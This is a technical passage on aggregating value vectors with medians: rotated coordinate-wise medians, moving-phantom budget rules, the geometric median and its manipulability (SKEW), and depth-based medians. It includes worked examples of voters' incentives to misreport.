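Another option is to draw the angle at random, independently of the reports. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) analyses this rule. If people care only about how far the outcome is from their own vector, truth-telling is optimal at every angle, so it is also optimal when the angle is random. In the paper's example, two people are at (1, 0), two at (0, 1) and one at (0, 0). The original axes give (0, 0), and the five people's distances from it total 4. Axes at 45 degrees give (0.5,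 0.5), which reduces the total to 3.54. A random draw stops anyone from choosing the angle that suits them, but it also makes the outcome depend on chance.

### Rotating the axes to raise welfare

A designer who is free to choose the axes might as well choose them to benefit the group. Gershkov and colleagues worked out when this is possible for two issues. They assume that each person's loss is the squared distance from their ideal point, that ideal points are independent draws from one distribution, and that the number of voters is very large. Under these assumptions the mean is the best outcome for the group, and they ask how close a coordinate-wise median can get to it.

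They measure efficiency as the average loss at the mean divided by the average loss at the median:

efficiency = V / (V + D²)

V is the sum of the variances on the two issues, and D is the distance between the mean and the median. Only D depends on the axes. The squared gap between a distribution's mean and median never exceeds its variance (a classical inequality), so D² is at most V and efficiency is at least 50% for any choice of axes.

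The guarantees are better when both issues have the same distribution. The difference between the two numbers is then symmetric around zero, so its median equals its mean. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes this difference one axis and the sum the other, so only the sum still has a gap between median and mean.

| Distribution of ideal points | Axes | Efficiency is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 50% |
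| Same on both issues, and independent | 45 degrees | 66.7% |
| Same, independent and log-concave | 45 degrees | 87.6% |

Log-concave distributions include the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. For example, suppose both numbers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The median of each number is 0.69, so the original axes give (0.69, 0.69). The median of the sum is 1.68, so the turned axes give (0.84, 0.84), which is closer to the mean, (1, 1). Turning the axes raises efficiency from 91% to 97%. Gershkov and colleagues checked that no other angle does better in this case.

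Rotating the axes can also move the median further from the mean. In another of their examples, each number is 0 with probability 0.4, 0.45 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.3. The mean of 0.435 is close to the median of 0.45. The sum of the two numbers has a mean of 0.87 but a median of 1, so the 45-degree axes raise D² from 0.00045 to 0.00845. If ideal points are distributed symmetrically around their mean, the median equals the mean on any axes, so rotation does not change the result.

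The US Congress made this kind of choice in 1974, when it switched from voting on appropriations one at a time to voting first on total spending, which resembles rotating the axes by 45 degrees. For value vectors, the equivalent would be to vote first on the total weight of two related principles and then on how to split it. The gains from rotating the axes depend on assumptions that may not hold, since two principles rarely have the same distribution of weights. Gershkov and colleagues also note that an agenda setter could use the same methods to serve their own interests.

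### When one value depends on another

The guarantee for coordinate-wise medians assumes separable preferences, but many people's values are linked. Someone might want a model to be candid only to the extent that it also protects privacy, so if either value gets a lower weight, they want a lower weight on the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that three people have ideal points (2, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 3). The first person's cost is

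u² + v² − 1.6uv

where u and v are the outcome's deviations from 2 on each coordinate. If everyone is honest, the median is (1, 2). The deviations are −1 and 0, so the first person's cost is 1.

If the first person reports (2, 1.2) instead, the median becomes (1, 1.2). The deviations are now −1 and −0.8, and the cost is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36. The others' reports keep the median's first coordinate at 1 or below, and given that, this person prefers a lower second coordinate. But the median is computed as if they wanted 2 on the second coordinate regardless of the first.

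The gain from lying depends on how strongly the values are linked. If the loss is u² + v² − 2ρuv, with ρ between −1 and 1, the best lie reduces it by at most a fraction ρ². That is 64% in this example, where ρ is 0.8, but 1% if ρ is 0.1. Any link breaks exact strategyproofness, but a weak one gives people little reason to lie.

*Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2020) gives a test that covers these cases. It applies when each person's loss comes from a norm, a general measure of distance that needn't be Euclidean. A coordinate-wise median is then strategyproof if and only if setting one coordinate of a deviation to zero never raises anyone's loss. The example fails this test because changing the deviation (−1, −0.8) to (−1, 0) raises the loss from 0.36 to 1.

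The test depends on the axes, so different axes may pass it. The example's cost function can also be written as

0.1(u + v)² + 0.9(u − v)²

which has no cross term. The sum and the difference are the eigenvectors of the matrix behind the cost function, the directions in which it only stretches. If all three people share this cost matrix, taking medians of the sum and the difference restores strategyproofness. The sums are 4, 0 and 4, and the differences are 0, 0 and −2, so the outcome is (2, 2). The repair concerns incentives only. The three people's total cost is 5.2 at this outcome, compared with 3.8 at the honest outcome on the original axes.

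When everyone has the same cost matrix Q, any axes a and b with aᵀQb = 0 pass the test, even if they aren't eigenvectors or don't look perpendicular on paper. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2022), in *Order Independence in Sequential, Issue-by-Issue Voting*, found that when a group settles one issue before voting on the next, the order of the votes has no effect on the result if and only if the issues meet the same condition.

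### When people link their values differently

There is little reason to expect everyone to share one cost matrix. Suppose one person cares about plain distance, a second gives squared gaps on the first coordinate four times as much weight, and a third has the linked cost function above. The first person's preferences require perpendicular axes, and the only perpendicular axes that the second person's preferences allow are the original ones. But the third person gains by lying when those axes are used, so no axes work for all three.

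Gershkov and colleagues proved that if people weight the coordinates differently but don't link them, and the possible weightings vary enough, only the original axes give a strategyproof median. They also proved that if people may link coordinates in any way as well, no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategyproof, whether or not it is a median. Border and Jordan had already found a version of the second result.

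If people measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates, only the original axes and those at 45 degrees to them give a strategyproof median in the plane. The same two sets work for every p-norm, which raises each difference to the power p before adding. Other axes work only when p is 2 (Euclidean distance), in which case any perpendicular axes do. A designer who doesn't know which p-norm people use can therefore choose either set, provided that nobody links the coordinates in some other way.

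### How far preferences can stray

A rule that isn't strategyproof for every preference may still be strategyproof for the preferences people actually have. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, found exactly which preferences keep each scheme strategyproof when coordinates are whole numbers. Their condition involves the outcomes that remain possible after a person reports truthfully. Suppose x is one of these, and y is any other outcome the scheme can select. If x lies in the box with the person's ideal point and y at opposite corners, the person must prefer x to y. When everybody has some influence at every level of every coordinate, the scheme is strategyproof if and only if all preferences satisfy this condition.

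In one of their examples, two people choose a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Either person alone can raise the outcome as far as 3, but it takes both to reach 4. The second person likes 4 best, then 1, then 2, and 3 least. If the first person reports 1 and the second truthfully reports 4, the outcome is 3, the second person's worst. The second person would do better by falsely reporting 1, which would make the outcome 1. An earlier theorem by Shigehiro Serizawa didn't exclude this preference because it compared too few outcomes.

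The condition is strictest when no single person's report can rule out any outcome. This is the case under the plain median with three or more people, so preferences must satisfy the box condition everywhere. If a scheme gives someone a veto, that person's report can rule out some outcomes, so the condition on their preferences is weaker. Berga (2002), in *Single-peakedness and strategy-proofness of generalized median voter schemes*, identified a similar maximal set of preferences for coordinates that vary continuously.

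Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, used the same idea to rank schemes on a single scale. They count one scheme as at least as manipulable as another if every preference that allows a person to manipulate the second also allows them to manipulate the first. By this measure, the plain median is among the most manipulable schemes, and a rule that always selects the same value is the least manipulable. A rule that keeps a default unless everyone wants to move in the same direction is less manipulable than the plain median.

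That ranking ignores how much a liar needs to know. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, a paper from November, counts how many other people's reports someone must see before they can lie *safely*. A safe lie might help and can't hurt, whatever the unseen reports turn out to be. For a median with phantoms on a scale with a top and a bottom, the answer is one plus the number of phantoms at the bottom or at the top, whichever is smaller. Applied to the earlier group of nine people and eight phantoms, this gives:

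| Phantoms at the default of 0 | People who must want an increase | Reports a liar must see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 of 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 of 9 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 of 9 | 1 |

Suppose someone in the last row most wants a weight of 3 but prefers keeping 0 to getting 1 or 2. If they see one colleague report 2, they know 3 is out of reach. Reporting 0 then blocks any change, so it can't leave them worse off than telling the truth. Under the plain median, they would need to see five reports before any lie was safe. Yoshimura proved that, for an odd number of people, no other scheme of this kind requires as much information.

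A second formula covers lists of yes-or-no principles and allows people to link them in any way. If a principle needs the support of q people out of n, its value is the smaller of q and n − q + 1. The lowest value on the list is the number of reports a liar must see. With nine people and majority rule on every principle, that number is five. Requiring unanimity for one principle reduces it to one. Vetoes and defaults therefore make it more important to keep reports secret until everyone has submitted theirs.

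### Weights that must add up to one

Values can also depend on one another because the designer requires them to add up to 1. The coordinate-wise median can break this requirement. For the three reports from earlier, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0), which adds up to 0. This point lies outside the *convex hull* of the reports, the set of all their weighted averages. Every point in the hull meets any linear requirement that all the reports meet, including a fixed total. The mean and the geometric median always lie in the hull, but people can manipulate both.

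With an odd number of people and two coordinates, the plain median always stays in the hull too. Gershkov and colleagues (2019) point out that it can leave the hull in three or more dimensions, or even in two if phantoms are added.

This suggests a remedy for three weights. The vectors that add up to 1 form a plane, so a designer can choose two perpendicular axes in it and take the median along each. If the number of people is odd and they care only about the outcome's distance from their own vector, the rule is strategyproof, and the outcome adds up to 1 with no negative weights. But the rule may not treat the principles equally. If one axis measures the first weight minus the second, the three single-minded reports produce (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives the third principle no weight. With four or more weights, the outcome still adds up to 1 but may include negative weights.

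### The intersection property

Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, study constraints that leave some room to move in every direction, such as a ceiling on the total. They assume that everyone's ideal point is feasible and that preferences satisfy the box condition. A rule that respects unanimity is then strategyproof if and only if it is a generalized median voter scheme with the intersection property, which keeps the outcome feasible.

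Their example has three people and two non-negative numbers that may add up to at most 1. The outcome's first number is the highest value that at least two people support, meaning that they reported it or more. Its second number is the highest value that at least one person supports. If the reports are (5/8, 2/8), (4/8, 2/8) and (2/8, 5/8), the outcome is (4/8, 5/8), which adds up to 9/8 and so exceeds the limit. The first two people support the first number and only the third supports the second, so the two coalitions share no member.

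If each number needs two supporters, any two winning coalitions share at least one person. That person's report was at least as high as the outcome on both coordinates and was within the ceiling, so the outcome must be within it too. In this example, the outcome is (4/8, 2/8).

The same argument works for any number of coordinates m. If each number needs the support of Q people out of n, at most n − Q people fail to support it. Someone must support all m numbers if m(n − Q) is less than n, which is the same as:

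mQ > (m − 1)n

With two coordinates, a strict majority is enough. With ten coordinates and 100 people, each number needs 91 supporters, so a small minority can keep every weight low. A less restrictive option, described by Barberà and colleagues, is to pick a box of outcomes that all respect the ceiling, use any generalized median voter scheme inside the box, and require unanimity to go outside it.

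A total of exactly 1 leaves no room to move in one direction, so their theorem doesn't apply directly. A designer could take the medians of all but one weight and give the remainder to the last. With three weights and an odd number of people, the two medians never add up to more than 1. But if u and v are the deviations on the first two weights, the deviation on the third is −(u + v), and the squared distance is

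u² + v² + (u + v)² = 2(u² + v² + uv)

The cross term now links the two weights, even for someone who cares only about distance. In the earlier notation, ρ is −0.5, so a lie can reduce the squared distance by up to 25%.

The problem goes away if people judge outcomes by *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences on all three weights. This distance is twice the largest of |u|, |v| and |u + v|, so setting u or v to zero never raises it. The rule therefore passes the test in Gershkov and colleagues' 2020 paper, but it still favours the principle that gets the remainder. If three people each put all their weight on a different principle, both medians are 0 and the last principle gets all the weight.

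### Moving phantoms

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, 2021) introduces *moving-phantom* rules, which treat every weight alike. These rules add n + 1 phantoms to the n reports on each weight, using the same phantom positions for every weight. All the phantoms start at 0, so every median is 0. The phantoms then move upwards, raising the medians, until the medians add up to 1.

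One version, called independent markets, places the phantoms at 0, t, 2t and so on up to nt, with a cap of 1, and raises t from 0. Take an invented group of three people:

| Person | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Fay | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Gus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ordinary medians are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. With moving phantoms, each median is the fourth smallest of seven numbers:

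| t | Phantoms | Medians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 |

The outcome is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Freeman and colleagues proved that every moving-phantom rule is strategyproof if people prefer outcomes closer to their own vector in L1 distance. A lie that lowers one median makes the phantoms move further, which raises other medians by the same total amount. The liar therefore can't gain more on those weights than they lose on the first.

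That balance is exact only for L1 distance. Suppose Fay reports (0, 0.25, 0.75). The phantoms stop at t = 0.225 and the outcome becomes (0.3, 0.25, 0.45). Her L1 distance from the outcome stays at 0.6, because the outcome moves 0.05 further from her ideal on the second weight and 0.05 closer on the third. But her Euclidean distance falls from 0.42 to 0.39. Euclidean distance squares each gap, so reducing the large gap on the third weight by 0.05 outweighs opening a gap of 0.05 on the second, which was exactly right before. A designer who uses this rule is therefore relying on people to care about L1 distance rather than Euclidean distance.

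Independent markets is *proportional*, meaning that if everyone puts all their weight on a single principle, each principle gets weight equal to its fraction of supporters. But the rule can override a unanimous preference. Suppose three people each give 0.8 to a shared principle and 0.2 to a different principle of their own. The phantoms stop at t = 1/6, and the shared principle gets only 0.5, while the other three get 0.17 each. Everyone would prefer to give the shared principle 0.8 and split the rest equally among the other three, which would cut each person's L1 distance from 0.67 to 0.27.

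Freeman and colleagues also describe a moving-phantom rule that minimises total L1 distance and is Pareto optimal, but it isn't proportional. In 2024, Felix Brandt, Matthias Greger, Erel Segal-Halevi and Warut Suksompong proved that, with three or more weights and L1 preferences, no rule can be strategyproof, Pareto optimal and proportional. The same year, Mark de Berg, Rupert Freeman, Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin and Markus Utke found a strategyproof rule outside the moving-phantom family that is continuous and treats all people and all weights alike. Researchers therefore don't yet have a complete list of the strategyproof rules for weights that must add up to 1.

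## Using the geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Unlike coordinate-wise medians, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Like the median on a line, it minimises social cost if everyone is honest, and no minority can move it arbitrarily far. But it isn't strategyproof, as Jia's theorem implies, and how much people can gain by lying depends on how the group's values are spread out.

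### Equal pulls

If each person pulls the outcome towards their own report with one unit of force, however far away that report is, the geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel. Everyone pulls equally hard because a small step towards a report shortens the distance to it by the length of the step, whether the report is near or far. If the pulls didn't cancel, a small step in the direction of the combined pull would reduce the total distance, so the point wouldn't be the geometric median. Under the mean, each person's pull grows with distance, which is why Ana could drag it wherever she liked.

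Write z for the outcome and x for a person's report. That person's pull is the unit vector

(x − z) / |x − z|

where |x − z| is the distance between them. At the geometric median, these vectors add up to zero. The outcome can also coincide with someone's report, in which case that person can hold it there as long as everyone else's combined pull is no more than one unit.

In the four-person example, the pulls cancel at (1/3, 0), where Ana and Dee pull in opposite directions, as do Ben and Chi. If four reports in a plane form the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the geometric median is where its diagonals cross. If one report lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that report is the geometric median.

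Only the direction of a pull matters, so some exaggeration has no effect. Goel and Hann-Caruthers point out that moving a report directly away from the geometric median leaves the outcome unchanged. If Ana reports (−3, 5) instead of (−1, 2), she still pulls the median in the same direction, so it stays at (1/3, 0).

### Computing it

With many reports, no general formula gives the geometric median exactly. The standard method is one that the Hungarian mathematician Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937. Setting the sum of the pulls to zero and rearranging gives

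z = (x₁/d₁ + x₂/d₂ + … + xₙ/dₙ) / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ)

where d₁ is the distance from z to the first report, and so on. The distances depend on z, so this isn't yet a solution. Weiszfeld's method starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. Each new guess is a weighted average of the reports in which closer reports count for more. Starting from the mean of our four reports, (0, 0.25), the first three steps give (0.06, 0.17), (0.12, 0.13) and (0.16, 0.10), on the way to (0.33, 0).

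Harold Kuhn proved that every step reduces the total distance until the method reaches the answer, and *The Fermat-Torricelli Problem and Weiszfeld's Algorithm in the Light of Convex Analysis* (2013) revisits his proof. The formula fails if a guess lands exactly on a report, because that report's weight becomes infinite. *RoPoLL* (2026), which uses the geometric median to combine scores from a panel of language model judges, avoids this by treating very small distances as if they were slightly larger. For large problems, *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of reports times the number of coordinates, apart from a factor that depends on the required accuracy. Computation is therefore rarely a reason to avoid the geometric median.

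### No axes and no impossible totals

The geometric median depends only on distances, so rotating everyone's reports rotates the outcome in the same way. This makes the median attractive for learned features, where the data can't determine which rotation is correct.

The geometric median also always lies in the convex hull of the reports, so if every report has the same total, the median has that total too. At any point outside the hull, everyone's pull has a component towards the hull, so the pulls can't cancel. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that when three people each put all their weight on a different value, reporting (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

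The geometric median is unique unless all the reports lie on one line, in which case an even number of people can produce a tie, as with the ordinary median. Its distance from the mean is at most the square root of the reports' total variance. In the four-person example, this limit is 1.92 and the actual distance is 0.42.

The designer still has to choose the units, because stretching one coordinate can change the outcome. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three reports at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on (0, 0), with one corner at (1, 0). The geometric median is the centre. Multiplying everyone's second number by 1.15 moves the median to (0.08, 0), even though the stretch doesn't move the centre or the corner at (1, 0). Two training runs that learn the same features at different scales could therefore produce different outcomes.

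The geometric median's protection against bad reports also doesn't extend to every use of the rule. Hoang (2024) proved in *The poison of dimensionality* that when training uses the geometric median of gradients, a minority of poisoned data can still control a linear model with enough parameters.

### How everyone in the group can gain

El-Mhamdi and colleagues show which outcomes a person can reach under the geometric median, where each report pulls the outcome toward itself with one unit of force. A person can reach exactly the points where the other reports' combined pull is at most one unit, and can get any of these points by reporting it. When four people each report two numbers, the points one person can reach are the triangle formed by the other three reports, including its interior.

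Ana's menu is the triangle with corners at Ben, Chi and Dee. The point in it closest to her ideal point is (−1, 0), at distance 2. If she tells the truth, she gets (1/3, 0), at distance 2.40. She can get (−1, 0) by reporting it, or by reporting (−3, 1), whose pull on (−1, 0) balances Dee's.

| Person | Distance if everyone is honest | Best lie | Distance after lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.40 | (−1, 0) | 2.00 |
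| Ben | 2.33 | (−0.38, 1.08) | 1.94 |
| Chi | 1.67 | (0.85, −0.77) | 1.39 |
| Dee | 1.20 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

Each row assumes that the other three people are honest. In every row, a person who tells the truth ends up 20% further from their ideal point than they would with their best lie, so α must be at least 0.2. The percentage is the same for everybody because it depends only on the angle between the diagonals, which is 56 degrees here. If the diagonals crossed at right angles, nobody in this group could gain by lying.

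Under the coordinate-wise median, an honest report always produces the point on a person's menu that is closest to their ideal point. The geometric median doesn't guarantee this. An honest report pulls the outcome straight towards the person's ideal point, but the outcome stops where everyone's pulls balance, and a different report might have brought it closer.

### No limit in the worst case

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use three voters to show how one can gain by misreporting. The first voter is so far to the right that their pull is always horizontal, the second is at (0, 0), and the third has an ideal point of (0, 3.46). Three equal pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart, so an honest report from the third voter produces (1, 1.73), at distance 2 from their ideal point. If they report (1.5, 2.60) instead, that point becomes the outcome and the distance falls to 1.73, a reduction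 by a factor of 2/√3, or about 1.15.

They then prove that the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α. Their proof places equal numbers of people at the four corners (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), where X is large. This group is nearly one-dimensional because its members disagree far more about the first number than about the second.

The geometric median of this group is (0, 0). If the outcome moves a little along the first axis, everyone is still almost straight ahead of it or straight behind it, so the directions of their pulls hardly change. The same move along the second axis changes those directions much more. The combined pull back towards the centre grows X² times as fast along the second axis as along the first.

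An additional voter can therefore move the outcome X² times as far on the first number as on the second. In a large group, that voter's menu is roughly an ellipse, which is 100 times as long as it is wide if X is 10. For some ideal points just outside the ellipse, an honest report produces an outcome on the edge that is far from the edge point closest to the ideal. The flatter the ellipse, the larger the factor by which a lie can reduce the outcome's distance from the voter's ideal.

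In the proof, the honest outcome with V other voters is V^(−3/2) away from what the liar wants, which is one millionth when V is 10,000. Lying can reduce this distance by a large factor, so the result rules out any guarantee on α. But the absolute gain, measured by ε, is negligible because the distance is so small to begin with.

### A limit for large groups

The same paper shows that α does have a limit in large groups whose members' reports are drawn independently from one smooth distribution. The limit depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average distance, evaluated at the distribution's geometric median. H describes how fast the others' combined pull grows as the outcome moves away from the median in each direction.

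Suppose the median is at the origin and there are V other voters. At a nearby point z, their average pull back towards the origin is about Hz. One more voter can hold the outcome there only if their single unit of force is enough to match V times this pull. Their menu is therefore approximately the set of points where

|Hz| ≤ 1/V

which is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more.

Take a person whose ideal point lies outside this ellipsoid. If an honest report produces z, their ideal point must lie in the direction Hz from z, because their pull has to cancel everyone else's. But z is the closest point on the menu only if their ideal point lies in the direction H(Hz) from z, perpendicular to the surface. When these two directions differ by an angle φ, an honest report can put the outcome up to 1/cos φ times as far from their ideal point as the best lie would.

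El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure the largest possible mismatch with a function they call SKEW:

SKEW(H) = the maximum over x of |x| |Hx| / (x·Hx) − 1

The fraction equals 1/cos φ, where φ is the angle between x and Hx. If the pull grows equally fast in every direction, x and Hx always point the same way and SKEW is 0. By the theorem, the geometric median is very likely to be α-strategyproof for an α as close to SKEW(H) as the designer likes, if there are enough voters.

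The theorem requires the distribution to have a smooth density on a convex region and a finite average distance from the origin, and the value vectors to have at least five dimensions. The smoothness condition excludes a group that sits exactly on four corners. The proof needs at least five dimensions to guarantee an area around the median that contains no reports but is large compared with the random error in the median's position.

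In two dimensions, SKEW has a simple formula:

SKEW(H) = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1

Λ is the largest eigenvalue of H divided by the smallest, so it compares how fast the pull grows in the fastest and slowest directions. If Λ is 4, SKEW is 5/4 − 1 = 0.25, so telling the truth can leave someone 25% further from the result than their best lie would. For higher dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show only that SKEW lies between the formula's value and Λ − 1. Kantorovich's inequality, a classical result about matrices, implies that the formula is exact in every dimension.

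### Wide disagreement and an empty middle

Strong disagreement on one dimension doesn't always produce a large Λ. The table applies the formula to two kinds of very large group, one with normally distributed reports and one with reports split equally among four corners. In both, the reports are more spread out on the first dimension than on the second.

| Spread on the first number relative to the second | Normal distribution: Λ | Normal: largest gain | Four corners: Λ | Four corners: largest gain |
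|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 5% | 16 | 113% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 13% | 100 | 405% |
| 40 | 4.1 | 26% | 1,600 | 1,901% |

A normal distribution has many people close to the median, and they pull the outcome back strongly whichever way it moves. The four-corner group has nobody in the middle to do this. A designer considering the geometric median should therefore check whether people fall into separate camps as well as how far apart they are.

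El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the effect in a simulation. They drew 500,000 two-number vectors from normal distributions and added 5,000 strategic voters with a shared target, about 1% of the votes. They chose a target that looked vulnerable and searched a grid of false reports for the best one. The gain from misreporting rose as they stretched the distribution. Their graph covers ratios of spread up to about 40, and its gain axis is labeled only up to 15%.

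That is less than the 26% the formula gives for a ratio of 40. The formula describes a single voter with a negligible share of the votes and the worst possible ideal point, whereas the simulation used a sizeable bloc and a target found by a rule of thumb. A grid search can also miss the best lie, so such a bloc could gain more than the simulation found.

### When the divisive issue is also the important one

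These results assume that people care only about straight-line distance. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider people who give some dimensions more weight. Such a person minimises |S(z − t)|, where t is their ideal point and the matrix S describes how much they care about each direction. The limit on their gain becomes SKEW(S⁻¹HS⁻¹).

For example, suppose Λ is 4 because people are polarised on the first number.

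| How much a person cares about the first number relative to the second | Λ for this person | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1 | 0% |
| Equally | 4 | 25% |
| Twice as much | 16 | 113% |

People who care most about the issue that divides the group have the strongest incentive to lie. This is a serious drawback for value vectors, because people often feel most strongly about the most divisive principles.

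El-Mhamdi and colleagues fear that the incentive to lie could reinforce itself. A liar's best report tends to be closer to the line or plane along which the other reports are spread. If many people lie in this way, the reports cluster even more tightly around that line or plane, which gives everyone a stronger reason to lie. In the end, people might ignore every dimension except the most polarised one.

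The four-person example shows how this could start. Ana's best lie is (−1, 0) and Dee's is (1, 0). If both tell these lies, all four reports have a second number of 0. Ana and Dee disagree about that number more than any other pair, but the reports no longer show it. With all four reports on one line, any point from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) is a geometric median, so the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule.

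The spiral is still the paper's conjecture, based on what the best lies look like. The paper doesn't prove that it happens or simulate repeated rounds of lying.

### Stretching the space before taking the median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the *skewed geometric median* as a remedy. The designer multiplies every report by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median and reverses the multiplication. A suitable Σ weakens people's pulls along polarised dimensions and strengthens them along the others. If people care only about distance, Σ should make the combined pull grow equally fast in every direction, which reduces SKEW to 0.

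Suppose equal numbers of people are at (8, 0), (−8, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Λ is 8, so one more voter in a large group could gain up to 59%. If the designer halves everyone's first number before taking the median, then doubles the median's first number, Λ falls to 1 and the incentive disappears.

Finding the right matrix is difficult in general because stretching the space also changes the median and everyone's distance from it, which changes H. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable matrix exists, whether there is only one (apart from its overall scale) and how to compute it.

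For some groups, no matrix works. In the four-person example, the skewed geometric median is (1/3, 0) for every Σ, because stretching the plane moves the point where the quadrilateral's diagonals cross along with its corners. In the group with equal numbers at the four corners (±X, ±1), no matrix can bring Λ below X². Neither group has the smooth distribution that the theorem assumes, so the question remains open for smooth distributions. The problem is even harder if people care about different dimensions, because a matrix that removes one person's incentive to lie may leave another's in place.

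A designer can instead go back to treating each number separately. Tournesol, a collaborative video-rating project with which Hoang is affiliated, does this. According to *Solidago* (2022), which describes the project's method, Tournesol combines people's scores for each item using a modified quantile close to the 20th percentile instead of the median. This favours items that nearly everyone rates well over items that half the community loves and half hates.

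### How much a liar has to know

One reply to these results is that people rarely know enough to exploit them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that finding the best lie takes information and computation, and that a liar risks exposure. They add that the very large gains in their worst-case theorem arise only when an ideal point is in a very precise location. A voter there would have to know the others' reports almost exactly to notice the opportunity.

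Smaller gains require much less information. In a large group, one vote can move the outcome only a tiny distance compared with how far most people's ideal points are from it. A lie changes that distance by only a tiny percentage, so α is close to 0 for them. But it can still increase their influence, meaning how far their vote moves the outcome towards their ideal point. The largest possible increase is again SKEW(H).

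Suppose Ida's ideal point is (10, 20), the others' median is (0, 0), and Λ is 4 because people are polarised on the first number. Her best lie is to pull in the direction (2, 1) instead of the honest direction, (1, 2). To work this out, she needs to know the others' median and Λ, but not anyone's individual report. The next table shows what happens if she gets Λ wrong.

| Ida's estimate of Λ | Her report | Increase in her influence |
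|---|---|---|
| 1, so she reports truthfully | (10, 20) | 0% |
| 2 | (20, 20) | 19% |
| 4, which is correct | (20, 10) | 25% |
| 8 | (20, 5) | 22% |
| Ignores the second number | (20, 0) | 12% |

An estimate wrong by a factor of two still gets her most of the possible gain. Even reporting no view on the second number, about which she feels more strongly, gets her a better result than answering honestly. An opinion poll or the results of an earlier vote could tell her enough. The argument about information is therefore convincing for extreme cases, but much weaker for gains of 10% or 20%.

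Ida's vote may matter so little in a large group that she doesn't bother to lie. This protection is weaker if an organisation can tell thousands of supporters how to vote, because the organisation has to estimate Λ only once for all of them.

A designer who assumes that people know only the distribution of the others' values can also use the Lugosi–Mendelson median, which statisticians developed for data with extreme values. Zampetakis and Zhang (2023) show in *Bayesian Strategy-Proof Facility Location via Robust Estimation* that this median is approximately strategyproof in this setting. Under mild assumptions about the distribution, its social cost also approaches the lowest possible as the group grows.

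We could also replace direct reporting with a more elaborate procedure. Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite a proof that the geometric median is *Nash-implementable*, meaning that some game produces the geometric median of the participants' true ideal points whenever each person's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. But the standard version of this result assumes that participants know one another's preferences, and they may have to report more than a single value vector.

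## Using medians based on depth

A point's *depth* measures how central it is among the reports, and a depth-based median is the point with the greatest depth. On a line, this is the ordinary median. *Statistical depth meets computational geometry* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2015) describes how to find it by ranking the reports from the outside inward. The most extreme reports get depth 1, the next pair get depth 2, and so on inward to the median. The same idea works in a plane, where the reports also have an outside and an inside.

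These medians don't depend on the designer's choice of axes or units. But they aren't strategyproof, and computing them exactly is hard when value vectors have many dimensions.

### Four ways to measure depth

With two coordinates, a point's *Tukey depth*, also called halfspace depth, is the smallest number of reports that any line through the point leaves on one side. Reports on the line count for both sides. With three coordinates the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

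In the four-person example, the coordinate-wise median (−1, 0) has a depth of only 1, because a ruler through it parallel to the line from Ana to Dee leaves Ben alone on one side. At (1/3, 0), where the diagonals cross, any ruler has at least one of Ana and Dee and at least one of Ben and Chi on each side, so the depth is 2. Any other point lies off at least one diagonal, and a ruler through it parallel to that diagonal has at most one report on the side away from the diagonal, so the Tukey median is (1/3, 0).

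The *simplicial depth* of a point is the number of triangles with reports as corners that contain it. Four reports form four triangles. Each has a diagonal as an edge, so all four contain (1/3, 0), where the diagonals cross. No other point is in more than three. With d coordinates, simplices with d + 1 corners replace the triangles.

The *Oja median* is the point that minimises the total area of the triangles it forms with each pair of reports. In our example, when a candidate point is inside the quadrilateral, the triangles on the four sides fill it exactly, so their areas sum to 6. The triangles on the two diagonals add to this unless the candidate lies on both diagonals. The total is 6 at (1/3, 0), where the diagonals cross, and 8 at (−1, 0).

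These three medians coincide, and equal the geometric median, whenever four reports form a convex quadrilateral. The *projection median* can differ. It uses a measure of how far out a point z is in its worst direction:

outlyingness(z) = the maximum over directions u of |u·z − median(u·x)| / MAD(u·x)

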